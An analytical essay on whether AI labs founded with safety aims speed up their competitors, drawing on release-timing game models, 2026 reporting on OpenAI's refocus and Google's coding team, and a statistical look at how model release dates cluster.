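# How a safety-focused AI lab can speed up its rivals

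## What the claim says and which labs it covers

Several companies that build the most capable AI systems were founded at least partly to make such systems safer. The usual examples are DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. Such a company can add to the dangers of AI in two ways. Its own models may do harm, because people misuse them or the company fails to control them. It may also speed up other developers, so that dangerous systems arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare for them. The claim that a safety-focused lab speeds up its rivals concerns only the second, and it could hold for a lab whose own models never hurt anyone. A rival here is any other developer working at or near the frontier, including large technology companies and Chinese labs. A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given time.

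People inside these labs accept that their work could speed up rivals. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warns of a scenario in which "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies". The company took the risk anyway because it argued that many serious safety problems may appear only in very capable models and that some safety methods work only on large ones. A lab far behind the frontier would not worry its competitors, but on Anthropic's argument it would also learn much less about the systems that matter.

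### Counterfactuals, months and net risk

A lab has sped up a rival if the rival reaches a given capability earlier than it would have in the counterfactual, a world without the lab or without one of the lab's actions. The pull-forward is the difference in months. If a rival would have trained a model with some skill in month 24 but trains it in month 21, the pull-forward is three months. The pull-forward is negative if the lab delays the rival, for instance by hiring away engineers the rival needed.

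Net-risk accounting weighs the risk a lab adds, including by speeding up rivals, against the risk it removes. Take some invented figures:

- Each month of pull-forward raises the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, because safety researchers lose a month.
- The lab's own models add 0.2 points.
- The lab's safety research, and the habits other firms pick up from it, remove 0.6 points.

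If the lab pulls its rivals forward by three months, the sum is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the lab makes the world slightly safer. If it pulls them forward by six months, the sum is 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.6 = +0.2, and the lab makes the world more dangerous. The break-even point is four months. So two people who agree about everything else can disagree about whether the lab makes the world safer, because one thinks it sped up its rivals by three months and the other thinks six.

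People can also disagree about how much a lost month matters. Anthropic describes a range of possibilities for how hard AI safety will be. If existing techniques are already largely sufficient, losing a month does little harm. If safety is achievable but needs a large scientific effort, losing a month leaves one less month for that effort. If the problem is close to unsolvable, extra time helps mainly if governments and companies use it to stop AI development. A month just before a dangerous system arrives also probably matters more than a month ten years earlier.

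The hardest part of the claim to pin down is what would have happened without the lab. Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent nearly seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered this in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He counted "race dynamics" and shorter timelines among the downsides of Anthropic's existence, but judged that the good it was placed to do outweighed them, and he felt worse about the AI landscape when he imagined it without the company. He was about to start work there, gave no figures, and wrote that he was less sure of the conclusion than he would like to be. He added in a footnote that anyone who imagines the world without Anthropic has to imagine what all its staff would be doing instead. Some might be at universities or in government, while others might be at OpenAI or Google, making those companies faster.

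Removing a whole lab from history is a much bigger change than removing one of its actions, so the founding of Anthropic could have had large effects on its rivals even if no single model release did. An action's effect also depends on how soon someone else would have done the same thing. If another company would have given the same demonstration five months later, the original can have sped up a rival by about five months at most, however strongly the rival reacted.

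### What "racing" can mean

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, some people concerned with AI safety objected that the release would worsen race dynamics. "Worsen race dynamics" can refer to at least three different events at a rival company, and showing that each one happened takes different evidence.

One is a change of dates, where the rival releases a model or starts training the next one earlier than it had planned. Outsiders can see release dates, but they can rarely see what the company had originally planned.

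Another effect is a diversion of effort, in which the rival moves researchers or compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models) from safety to capabilities, the work that makes models better at tasks in general. A change of dates often brings some diversion with it. A company that moves a launch forward by three months still has to train the model, so it has to take the time from other work, such as product design, user trials or safety evaluation, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Cuts to product design may not harm safety. Diversion can also happen without a change of dates. Counting months of pull-forward would miss a rival that keeps its launch date but halves its testing, even though that rival has become more dangerous.

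In the remaining sense, a lab speeds up a rival when the rival learns from the lab that a method works, or how to carry it out, sooner than it otherwise would have. A company can study a competitor's published method without hurrying, keep its safety team intact and still reach the next capability sooner. This is arguably not racing, but it belongs here because it speeds up the rival.

The remedies also differ. If a lab holds back a product, its rivals are under less pressure to launch sooner, but they can still learn from any paper it has already published. Keeping methods secret limits what rivals can learn without reducing the commercial pressure on them.

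### Why an earlier announcement need not mean an earlier capability

Release dates are the easiest evidence to collect, but they can be misleading about when a lab reached a given capability. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. In March 2023 it said it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed. Dating Anthropic's capability by the public release would put it most of a year too late.

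A rival's hurried release can cause the opposite error. According to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's book about DeepMind and its chief executive Demis Hassabis, OpenAI released ChatGPT in haste after a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. This is a second-hand account of a company's motives and should carry limited weight. If it is right, the rumour changed when ChatGPT was released, but it cannot have changed when OpenAI became able to build the underlying model, since OpenAI must already have had the model to release it in a hurry.

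A rival might finish training a model in January, plan to release it in September and, under pressure, release it in June. The pressure would bring the release forward by three months but would not bring the capability forward at all, because the model was already trained.

That zero may not last, because an early release brings in revenue and users sooner, and the company can spend the revenue on its next model. The release also shows other companies what customers want. According to the review, Mallaby concludes that the incentives for gradual release collapsed once consumers had taken to ChatGPT. An early announcement can therefore make later capabilities arrive sooner, at the same company or at others, but each step needs its own evidence beyond the change of date.

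### Which labs count

A safety-focused lab is an AI developer whose founders said that reducing the dangers of advanced AI was a main reason for starting it, regardless of what the lab did later. Four companies best fit this definition.

DeepMind is the oldest of these labs. Mustafa Suleyman founded it with Hassabis in 2010 (Fortune, 2019). Google bought the company in January 2014, and *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that the deal included creating an ethics board.

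OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research organisation. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing under certain conditions.

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. The company has said that it generally does not publish its capabilities research, because it does not want to speed up progress in the field.

Ilya Sutskever and two cofounders announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 as a company free of "product cycles" (Hetzner, 2024). The company nonetheless plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead".

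Each of these entries is open to dispute. The case for including DeepMind rests heavily on the terms of its sale to Google. The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* reports that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, said Google's offer was, to the best of his knowledge, not the highest, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board. That is good evidence that the founders cared enough about safety to give something up for it. But three years after the sale, DeepMind still would not say who sat on the board or what it discussed. DeepMind has also belonged since 2014 to one of the richest companies in the industry, so it counts both as a safety-focused lab that may have sped up others and as part of the rival that OpenAI and Anthropic may have sped up.

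### OpenAI and its charter

OpenAI is the most important case, and its charter shows why people disagree about it. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) there as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It was concerned that the last stage of development could become a race without time for safety precautions. OpenAI said it would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI would work out the details case by case.

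The promise to step aside did little to limit racing. It applied only near the end of the race and only in favour of a project that shared OpenAI's values, and OpenAI itself would decide whether a project qualified. In the same charter, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, because advocacy alone would not be enough. A company that follows that rule puts pressure on its competitors every year, while the promise to step aside might never apply. OpenAI was then publishing most of its research and expected to publish less over time because of safety and security concerns.

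OpenAI's statement of its principles no longer includes the promise. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, published on 26 April, expected only "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, compared the two documents and found no mention of stepping aside in the new one.

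Changes to the company's mission statement support the same conclusion, though less firmly than headlines suggest. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording year by year and finds that the 2024 version dropped all mention of safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects the loss of the word "safely" with the company's restructuring into a for-profit business. Yet the remaining sentence, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, is almost word for word the mission in the 2018 charter, which made its safety commitments in the surrounding paragraphs. Altman's principles also still include work on safe systems and technical alignment. The loss of the promise to stop competing is stronger evidence, because that promise would have obliged the company to make a sacrifice.

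The verdict on safety-focused labs as a group depends largely on whether OpenAI counts as one, and until when. Many of the largest effects that people attribute to such labs come from OpenAI, above all from the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and from ChatGPT in November 2022. Without OpenAI, the only examples left are DeepMind, Anthropic and a young company with no product cycle. Counting OpenAI only until the 2024 change of wording makes little difference, since GPT-3 and ChatGPT both came earlier. To exclude ChatGPT, one has to argue that OpenAI stopped being safety-focused well before the end of 2022, perhaps when it took Microsoft's first billion dollars in 2019, or that it never was.

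GPT-3 is also hard to classify. Anthropic has written that members of its future founding team, then at OpenAI, developed scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's error to its size, training data and training compute, and then led the effort to train GPT-3. GPT-3 would exist even if Anthropic had never been founded, so it can't count as an effect of Anthropic's founding. But someone judging the influence of safety-minded researchers, whichever company employed them, would count it.

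The founders' stated purpose is a better test of whether a lab is safety-focused than its later conduct. A conduct test would exclude a lab once it behaved like an ordinary competitor, just as it began to push its rivals hardest, so the group would look harmless by definition. OpenAI qualifies throughout under the stated-purpose test, but its effects need to be counted separately so that readers who don't consider it safety-focused can subtract them.

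### What passes from a lab to its rivals

A channel is a route by which a lab's existence or actions change how fast a rival advances. What travels along it differs from case to case:

- Product launches create pressure. A rival that loses customers, or fears losing them, has a reason to release sooner.
- Demonstrations change belief. A rival sees that something is possible and puts people and money into it.
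- Published research carries knowledge, such as a training method or a scaling law.
- Copying also carries knowledge, but without the lab's help. A rival studies a product on sale, or trains its own model on the product's outputs, a technique known as distillation.
- Investment carries money. Investors who see one lab's valuation climb may decide to fund its competitors.
- Cloud deals affect compute. A lab's orders can help a hyperscaler, a company that runs very large cloud data centres, to pay for capacity that rivals later use. They can also take chips that rivals wanted.
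- People take skills and ideas with them when they change employers or start companies of their own, and the lab they leave may slow down as a result.

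## Product launches that take customers from rivals

A product launch can speed up a rival in three steps. First, the launch wins users or revenue that the rival had or expected. The rival's managers then move staff and compute to the threatened products. As a result, the rival's next models arrive sooner, or do better in the contested market, than they otherwise would have.

A product launch may not speed up rivals. It may mostly attract people who had never paid for an AI product, so rivals lose few customers. A rival that loses revenue has less to spend on chips, which slows it down. If its managers move compute to the threatened product, that compute may be used to answer customers' requests instead of training the next model.

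Even when all three steps happen, the rival may shift work between products without speeding up overall. If it moves fifty engineers from video to coding, its coding models improve sooner (a positive pull-forward) and its video models improve later (a negative one).

### The release-timing game

In 1985 Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed this kind of pressure between two firms that each choose when to adopt a new technology. Each has reasons to wait, but a firm that waits too long lets the other go first. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the release of AI models. Qi labels the preprint "preliminary and incomplete".

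In Qi's game, two firms start developing a model at time 0, and each picks a release time t. A firm's profit is the product of three terms:

profit = e^(−rt) × q(t) × market share

The first term discounts income at rate r, because later income is worth less. The second is the model's quality, which rises with development time but at a slowing rate. The firm that releases first gets a market share of α, which is more than half, and the other gets 1 − α.

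Qi's worked example sets quality at 1 − e^(−γt). Take γ = 1, r = 0.1 and a first-mover share of 0.6. A firm with no competitor waits until t = ln(11) ≈ 2.40, when the gain from a slightly better model no longer exceeds the loss from delay. By then the model has reached 91% of its maximum quality, and the whole market is worth 0.715 to the firm.

With a competitor, each firm compares going first with going second. Once the first firm has released, the second has no reason to hurry, so it also releases at 2.40 and earns 0.4 × 0.715 = 0.286. Going first earns the same when 0.6 × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)) = 0.286, which gives t ≈ 0.72. Both firms would rather be second before that time and first after it, when each would try to release just ahead of the other. The first release therefore comes at 0.72, when the model is at only 51% of maximum quality. If one unit of time is a year, competition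 has brought the first release forward by about 20 months.

The result is sensitive to the first-mover share. A share of 0.55 puts the first release at about 1.05, and a share of 0.7, which Qi uses in his illustration, puts it at 0.38. Qi assumes these shares rather than measuring them. The history of coding tools suggests that the first-mover share may be lower than 0.7 in that market. OpenAI sold developers access to its models from 2020 and launched its first coding tool, Codex, in 2021, according to Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one*. But by early 2026 it was trying to regain those customers from Anthropic.

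The preprint contradicts itself about when the second firm releases. In Qi's main proposition, both firms release together at the early date, but in his worked example the follower waits until the date that a lone firm would choose. If both released at 0.72, each would get half the market and earn 0.238, and either could do better by waiting until 2.40 and earning 0.286. So only the worked example fits Qi's formulas. This matters to anyone who treats same-day launches as evidence of racing, because only the main proposition predicts them.

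If the follower waits, the game only weakly supports the claim that launches speed up rivals. A firm hurries because it fears a rival's future launch, but once the rival has launched, the follower takes as long as it would have with no competitor. Quality in the game also depends only on development time, so the capability pull-forward is zero by assumption. A larger figure would require adding something that Qi leaves out, such as a firm hiring more researchers because it is losing customers.

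Qi also finds that more firms mean earlier releases. He keeps the first firm's share at α and splits the rest equally among the others. With α = 0.6, a third firm moves the first release from 0.72 to about 0.28, and a fourth moves it to about 0.18. This result assumes that the leader keeps 60% of the market however many rivals it has. If the leader instead always gets one and a half times as much as each follower, the same ratio as 60 to 40, a third firm leaves the date at 0.72.

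### How the number of labs affects their speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the speed of AI development. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, so a lab that wants to go faster has to take compute away from its customers.

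In Gan's model, each lab that gets through the period has a business of fixed value, and one lab also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize; in the main calibration, a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's business, so they all have some reason to go slowly.

Gan summarises the choice in a hurdle: the amount by which one more month of delay must cut the accumulated risk of catastrophe before a lab will accept it. When the labs are evenly matched, the hurdle is

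N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. An extra lab raises the first term because each lab's research then causes a smaller part of the total danger, so each lab ignores more of the harm from going faster. The second term also rises, since there is one more competitor from which to take the prize. For three labs Gan uses r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, which gives 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A single rule chosen to suit all the labs together would have a hurdle of just 0.25%.

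The table shows what happens as the number of labs changes. The last column comes from a variant of Gan's formula for labs whose individual danger stays constant when others enter.

| Labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Hurdle if each lab's danger is constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 8.3 |
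| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 8.0 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 7.5 |

The 18 months for three labs is an input to the model. Gan took it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and chose κ so that three labs would spend that much. The figure is therefore not evidence of how fast real labs race. The model's results are the other rows, which show how the assumed race would change with fewer or more competitors.

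In those rows, removing one lab from three lengthens the takeoff period by almost ten months, but removing one from five changes nothing, because four labs already spend all the compute they can on research. So even a reader who accepts Gan's numbers could conclude that founding one more safety-focused lab had either a very large effect or none, depending on how many serious competitors there would have been without it.

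In the first four columns, Gan also assumes that total danger at a given speed stays the same when a lab joins, which means that each existing lab becomes less dangerous. He does this to isolate the strategic effect. If each lab's danger is instead held constant, the hurdle peaks at three labs and then falls, so a fourth or fifth lab can make the others spend a smaller share on research. Total risk still rises in the cases he calculated because more labs are running, so adding a lab can make the world more dangerous without speeding up any of its rivals.

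The model's main gap for product launches is that a lab's payoff does not include revenue from customers. A lab in the model can take compute away from its customers without losing income, and its total compute grows at the same rate however much it sells. Real labs pay for chips partly with sales revenue, so a launch that takes a rival's customers could leave the rival more eager to go faster but less able to pay for the chips it would need.

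### When a rival gives up

In older models of research races, a firm that falls behind may instead stop trying. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces this idea to papers from the 1980s by Fudenberg and colleagues and by Christopher Harris and John Vickers. Their models cover contests such as patent races, in which firms watch each other's progress and respond. Suppose a patent is worth 100 and staying in the race costs 10. A firm with an even chance of winning stays in. If a competitor's advance cuts that chance to 5%, staying in is worth only 5, so the firm drops out, and the leader can then slow down.

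On this view, a lab that pulls far enough ahead slows its rivals. Even in Qi's game, a firm that develops much more slowly than the other can profit so little from coming second that it leaves the market.

Fudenberg and Koh's own model of AI development gives the opposite result. In the cautious strategy they study, the leading firm sometimes pauses to let safety research catch up, but the firm behind always develops at full speed. Disaster risk in their model depends only on the most capable system, so a follower adds no danger by catching up, and its profits rise with its own capability. They also assume that development has no direct cost, which is the main reason firms give up in the older models.

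The AI market is only partly like a patent race, because customers still buy the second-best model and a company that is behind in one generation can lead in the next. But frontier development is very expensive, so a small developer could well drop out where Google would not. A launch will probably spur rivals that are close behind and discourage those that are far behind or short of money.

### OpenAI's code red and its refocus of March 2026

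OpenAI went through two internal emergencies within four months, and only the second was a response to a safety-focused start-up. The first came in December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" after Google's latest Gemini model overtook ChatGPT on public leaderboards. Tech Brew reported that he set other projects aside to improve ChatGPT. However, OpenAI seems to have kept launching new projects at much the same pace. Qi adds that companies were holding models only briefly before release and that managers overruled employees who asked for delays. That would be direct evidence of earlier releases, perhaps with less testing, but Qi attributes it only to unnamed "industry sources".

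Anthropic provoked the second emergency. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told a company-wide meeting that Anthropic's success should be a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI must not let "side quests" distract it. The Wall Street Journal reported the meeting on 16 March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*. Simo wanted the company to concentrate on coding and business customers, where Anthropic had done well with Claude Code and Cowork. According to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, Altman and the research chief, Mark Chen, were choosing which work to cut.

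The motive is unusually clear here because a senior manager named the competitor to her staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools* calls Anthropic's rise the immediate trigger. But these accounts all draw on the same Wall Street Journal report, so their agreement adds little evidence.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's total number of customers was falling. Quartz also reports Simo as saying that Codex had more than two million weekly users, about four times as many as in January, so OpenAI's coding business was growing fast when she gave her warning. Anthropic had apparently taken customers that OpenAI hoped to win, and that was enough to make OpenAI's managers act.

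On 24 March OpenAI announced the end of Sora, its video-generation app, to save staff time and compute as competition from Anthropic and Google increased, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI also dropped its plan, still in place a week earlier, to move video into ChatGPT, and stopped developing ChatGPT as a place to make purchases, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). VentureBeat relayed a report that a licensing deal to bring Disney's characters to Sora was also off.

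Sora might not have lasted long anyway. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day and that its daily users fell to less than half their peak of about a million. Axios mentions other reasons for the closure, including a possible stock-market listing, scarce computing power and legal trouble over deepfakes. Anthropic's success may have brought the closure forward by some months but was probably not the only cause.

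Some of what OpenAI saved did go to the contested market. Before the announcement, the company had reportedly moved Sora's computing power to a new model for coding and business products, code-named Spud. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, the chips were for running Spud. Running a model for customers earns money but does not train its successor, so at most part of the saving went directly into faster research.

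The Sora researchers were not reassigned along with the chips. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reported that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, the team would continue to work on simulating the physical world to advance robotics. These reports also give no sign that OpenAI took people or compute from safety work. The known cuts were to consumer products, and the end of Sora removed one source of deepfakes.

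OpenAI had already released GPT-5.4 and an updated Codex app when Simo spoke, so they came too early to be results of the refocus. Spud is a better candidate because OpenAI gave it Sora's chips, but the company had evidently developed it before the cuts. The extra chips could have let OpenAI serve Spud to more customers sooner, but closing Sora probably did almost nothing to speed up the development of the model's capabilities.

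### Google's coding strike team

Google also reacted to Anthropic a few weeks later. In April 2026, Google DeepMind formed a group of researchers and engineers to improve the programming skills of its Gemini models. The Information first reported the news, and other outlets then summarised its report. Capital Brief linked the team to pressure from Anthropic's recent model releases, and The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* reported that Google's researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better.

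Google's choice of people suggests that it took the coding problem seriously. Sebastian Borgeaud, who led the team, had previously run Gemini's pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. Google co-founder Sergey Brin and DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, were directly involved. Brin required every Gemini engineer to use the company's internal AI agents for complex tasks.

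Reuters separately reported, citing one unnamed person, that Brin had urged DeepMind to move faster at an April meeting with hundreds of employees (*Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, carried by The Indian Express). Anthropic was previewing its powerful Claude Mythos model at the time. Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) found that Google was also combining several coding projects to speed up progress. Part of Google's response was thus to remove duplication, which can speed up work without taking anyone off other projects.

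By July Google had given the team, which was originally meant to be temporary, a formal structure and a wider task, The Information reported. The team was now to change how Google trained its models so that they improved at coding and other office work, such as making presentations. Google would have had less reason to do this if it had expected to close the gap within a few months.

There is little sign that Google has sped up its releases. It launched two models from its smaller, cheaper Flash line, Gemini 3.5 Flash in May and 3.6 Flash in July. But the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro missed target dates in June and July, according to *谷歌AI人事动荡* (肖, 2026), a Chinese-language commentary on Google's troubles. Reuters' sources said Google held the flagship back for two months because internal tests showed that it still lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding.

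Anthropic's success may therefore have delayed a Google release. A model that Google would have launched against weaker competition was no longer good enough, so the company kept working on it. Qi's game leaves out this effect because its customers respond to the order of release, not to which model is better. The strike team may still have sped up Google's research, since without it Google might have reached the same coding ability even later. But a gain of several months is hard to see in a year when the main product was late.

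The pressure also contributed to a reorganisation at Google. On 5 August Google replaced Hassabis as head of DeepMind with Kavukcuoglu, and the next day staff learned that some teams were moving from DeepMind to other parts of Google. Reuters connected the reorganisation to Google's effort to build the best model. Hassabis had pursued a wider range of research than Google's competitors, so a narrower focus on Gemini moves effort from other scientific projects to commercial competition. That could speed up Gemini in the long run, but reorganisations slow work in the short run, and two of Gemini's original technical leaders left that same week to start a company.

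Google kept competing, though some observers had wondered whether it would leave the race. The models of discouraged laggards predict that a company far enough behind will leave. But Google can pay for AI research from its other businesses, so its persistence is weak evidence of how a smaller company would react.

### From reassigned resources to months

Neither company has published the plans it had before Anthropic's coding products became popular. Keegan's *Google DeepMind builds “strike team” to catch up to Anthropic models* links both companies' reactions to Claude Code. A later item on the same news page shows that OpenAI had GPT-5.5 on the market by June, about three months after the refocus, but OpenAI may have planned to release it by then all along.

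Gan's model offers a rough way to convert compute into time. In his calibration, a lab that moves one more percentage point of its compute into capability research reaches the end of the 18-month takeoff period 0.11 months sooner. If OpenAI's cuts freed 5% of its compute and all of it went into research, the company would gain about half a month. The 5% is invented, and Gan assumes the returns to compute rather than measuring them, but the example shows why dropping a prominent product might bring a company's next models forward by weeks, not half a year.

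Moving effort into coding could have a larger effect than moving it into most other products, because AI companies use coding tools to build AI. Brin told Google's staff that better coding was a step towards AI that could improve itself. The company has been training models on its private code. It can't release these models, but they may help its engineers work faster. If such tools made all of Google's research 5% faster, work that would have taken 18 months would take about 17. The shift to coding would then speed up Google's research, but only after a delay and only to the extent that Google would not have built the same tools anyway.

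Anthropic's effect on the two companies also depends on how much pressure they faced from others. The December code red shows that OpenAI would have faced strong pressure from Google even without Anthropic. (If DeepMind counts as a safety-focused lab, that episode is part of the total effect.) Google was alarmed by ChatGPT in 2022, before Anthropic sold a product. But OpenAI moved staff to ChatGPT during the code red, and towards coding and business tools in response to Anthropic's success. The best-supported effect of Anthropic's launches is that two larger rivals focused on coding earlier than they otherwise would have. The reported changes are consistent with OpenAI's overall progress coming a few weeks earlier, and Google's releases up to August 2026 showed no overall speed-up.

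## Testing for a response in release dates and market prices

Google's coding team and Simo's warning to OpenAI's staff show how two companies reacted to Anthropic's products in the spring of 2026, but two cases are too few to establish whether rivals usually respond to a release. Testing that requires examining many releases. A response could appear in the dates of other companies' releases or in share and bond prices.

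### The launches of 5 February 2026

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) noted that the launches came within minutes of each other. According to ForkLog's *OpenAI Counters Anthropic with the Release of GPT-5.3 Codex* (2026), the companies had planned to launch at the same time, but Anthropic then moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. El Español's *La guerra entre ChatGPT y Claude se agrava* (2026) gives the planned time as 10 a.m. on the US west coast. That article credits the news site TechCrunch for other details, so both accounts may come from one original report.

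The word "counters" in ForkLog's headline is misleading if, as the article reports, both companies had already planned to launch at 10 a.m. In that case, OpenAI was not responding to Anthropic's launch. One company may have learned the other's date and matched it, or both may have picked that week because they were advertising during the Super Bowl three days later.

In the only reported change of plan, Anthropic moved a release 15 minutes earlier. Neither company could have improved its model in that time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* attributed the company's recent progress in coding to research projects that had lasted months or years.

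### How often releases coincide by chance

OpenAI and Anthropic released models close together twice more in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, a week after Anthropic's then-latest model (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026). On 22 September, the two companies again launched models on the same day (Riley, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters with two cheaper GPT-6*, 2026).

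Such pairs are evidence of a response only if they are more common than chance would produce, which depends on how often companies release models. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 flagship releases by seven developers between March 2023 and 16 July 2026. This is one newsletter writer's count, and it depends on what he considered a flagship.

If releases come at random, on average once every d days, the chance of at least one in the next week is 1 − e^(−7/d). The table applies this formula to Segreto's counts. The last two columns give his averages for the two companies.

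| Period | Releases | Days per release | Chance of another within a week | Anthropic's average gap (days) | OpenAI's average gap (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 14 March 2023 | 8 | 37 | 17% | – | – |
| 2024 | 12 | 31 | 21% | 116 | 103 |
| 2025 | 24 | 15 | 37% | 55 | 52 |
| To 16 July 2026 | 23 | 8.6 | 56% | 29 | 35 |

By 2026, more than half of all releases would have been followed by another within a week even if companies had ignored each other. In 2023, it would have been fairly unusual for two releases to fall that close together by chance.

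The chance is lower for a particular pair of companies. With one OpenAI release every 35 days, the chance that one falls in the week after a given Anthropic release is 18%. Anthropic made about seven flagship releases in the period to mid-July, so by chance alone, one or two of them should have been followed by an OpenAI release within a week. The two observed pairs, in February and April, are about that number.

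The same-day launches are harder to dismiss. If OpenAI releases models only on working days, it releases one on about one working day in 25, so a given Anthropic launch has a 4% chance of sharing its date. At Segreto's rates, Anthropic would have made about nine releases by 22 September, and the probability of two or more shared dates by chance is about 5%. But OpenAI's September models were cheaper ones, which a count of flagship models might leave out. If OpenAI made a notable release every 15 working days, the probability would be about 12%. The two companies may well have been matching dates, but two shared dates are too few to be conclusive.

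### Why shorter gaps are weak evidence of racing

The average gap between releases fell by about half at both Anthropic and OpenAI between 2024 and 2025, and fell again in 2026. Racing could produce that pattern, but Segreto's simpler explanation for part of it is that companies began releasing smaller updates instead of saving their improvements for a yearly flagship. A company that switches from a six-point improvement every 60 days to a three-point improvement every 30 days is still progressing at the same speed.

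The time between model releases across the industry has also shrunk because more companies are releasing models. Segreto extends that trend to forecast a new frontier model every day by about 2029, though he is sceptical of the forecast.

A company might still be reluctant to wait, because models can lose popularity quickly. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses records from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to more than 400 models. In the last three months of the data, ending in April 2026, only 35% of the ten most-used models were still in the top ten twelve weeks later. A company that holds back a finished model for a month could lose a large part of the time in which that model sells best.

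Companies kept their places much longer than models did, with 85% of the top ten developers still in the top ten after the same twelve weeks. Much of the turnover among models must therefore come from companies replacing their own products, and a developer that launches a month late probably doesn't lose most of its customers.

### A better test of release dates

A proper test would estimate each lab's chance of releasing on a given day and ask whether a rival's recent release raises it. Statisticians call this a hazard model. A simple version is

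h = h₀(a) × exp(b × R + c × X)

Here h is the chance that a lab releases today, and a is the number of days since its own last release. The baseline h₀ captures the lab's own cycle, since a lab that released on Monday is unlikely to release again on Wednesday. R equals 1 if a rival has released in the previous ten working days and 0 if not. X stands for other influences on the release date. The coefficient b measures how the lab responds to its rivals' releases, and a value of zero means it ignores them.

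Suppose OpenAI has a 4% chance of releasing on an ordinary working day and b is 0.41. Since e^0.41 is about 1.5, a rival's release raises the daily chance to 6%. Over ten working days, OpenAI's chance of releasing rises from 34% to 46%. So even with a 50% increase in the daily chance, only about one in eight rival launches would be followed within that time by an OpenAI release that would otherwise have come later.

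The other influences matter because they can make releases cluster when nobody is responding to anybody:

- Conferences and holidays fix some dates. In Borri and colleagues' calendar of releases, Amazon announced its Nova 2 models at its re:Invent conference on 2 December 2025, the same day that Mistral released Mistral Large 3. MiniMax, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba all released models between 12 and 16 February 2026, just before the Lunar New Year.
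- Chip deliveries can put several labs on the same schedule. If they receive a new generation of chips in the same quarter, they may finish training their next models at about the same time.

The test could also check whether a lab's releases cluster just before its rivals' releases. A conference would produce clusters both before and after, while a simple reaction would produce them only after. But labs may also hurry to release before a launch they have heard about. A study that looked only for reactions after a launch would miss this, and in Qi's release-timing game it would find nothing.

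There may be too few releases to run this test well. A standard formula gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level of significance:

number of releases = 7.85 ÷ (p × (1 − p) × b²)

where p is the share of days on which R equals 1. In the best case, p is one half. Detecting a 50% increase in the daily chance then takes about 190 releases, and detecting a doubling takes about 65. Segreto's whole list has 67. It includes only about twenty releases by OpenAI, so a study of OpenAI alone could reliably detect a response only if a rival's launch multiplied its daily chance of releasing by about 3.5.

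More frequent releases don't fully solve the problem, because they also leave fewer periods without a recent rival release to use for comparison. At the pace of early 2026, one of OpenAI's rivals had released a flagship model in the previous two weeks about 70% of the time. A researcher could count only Anthropic's releases as R, but would then miss any response to Google's releases.

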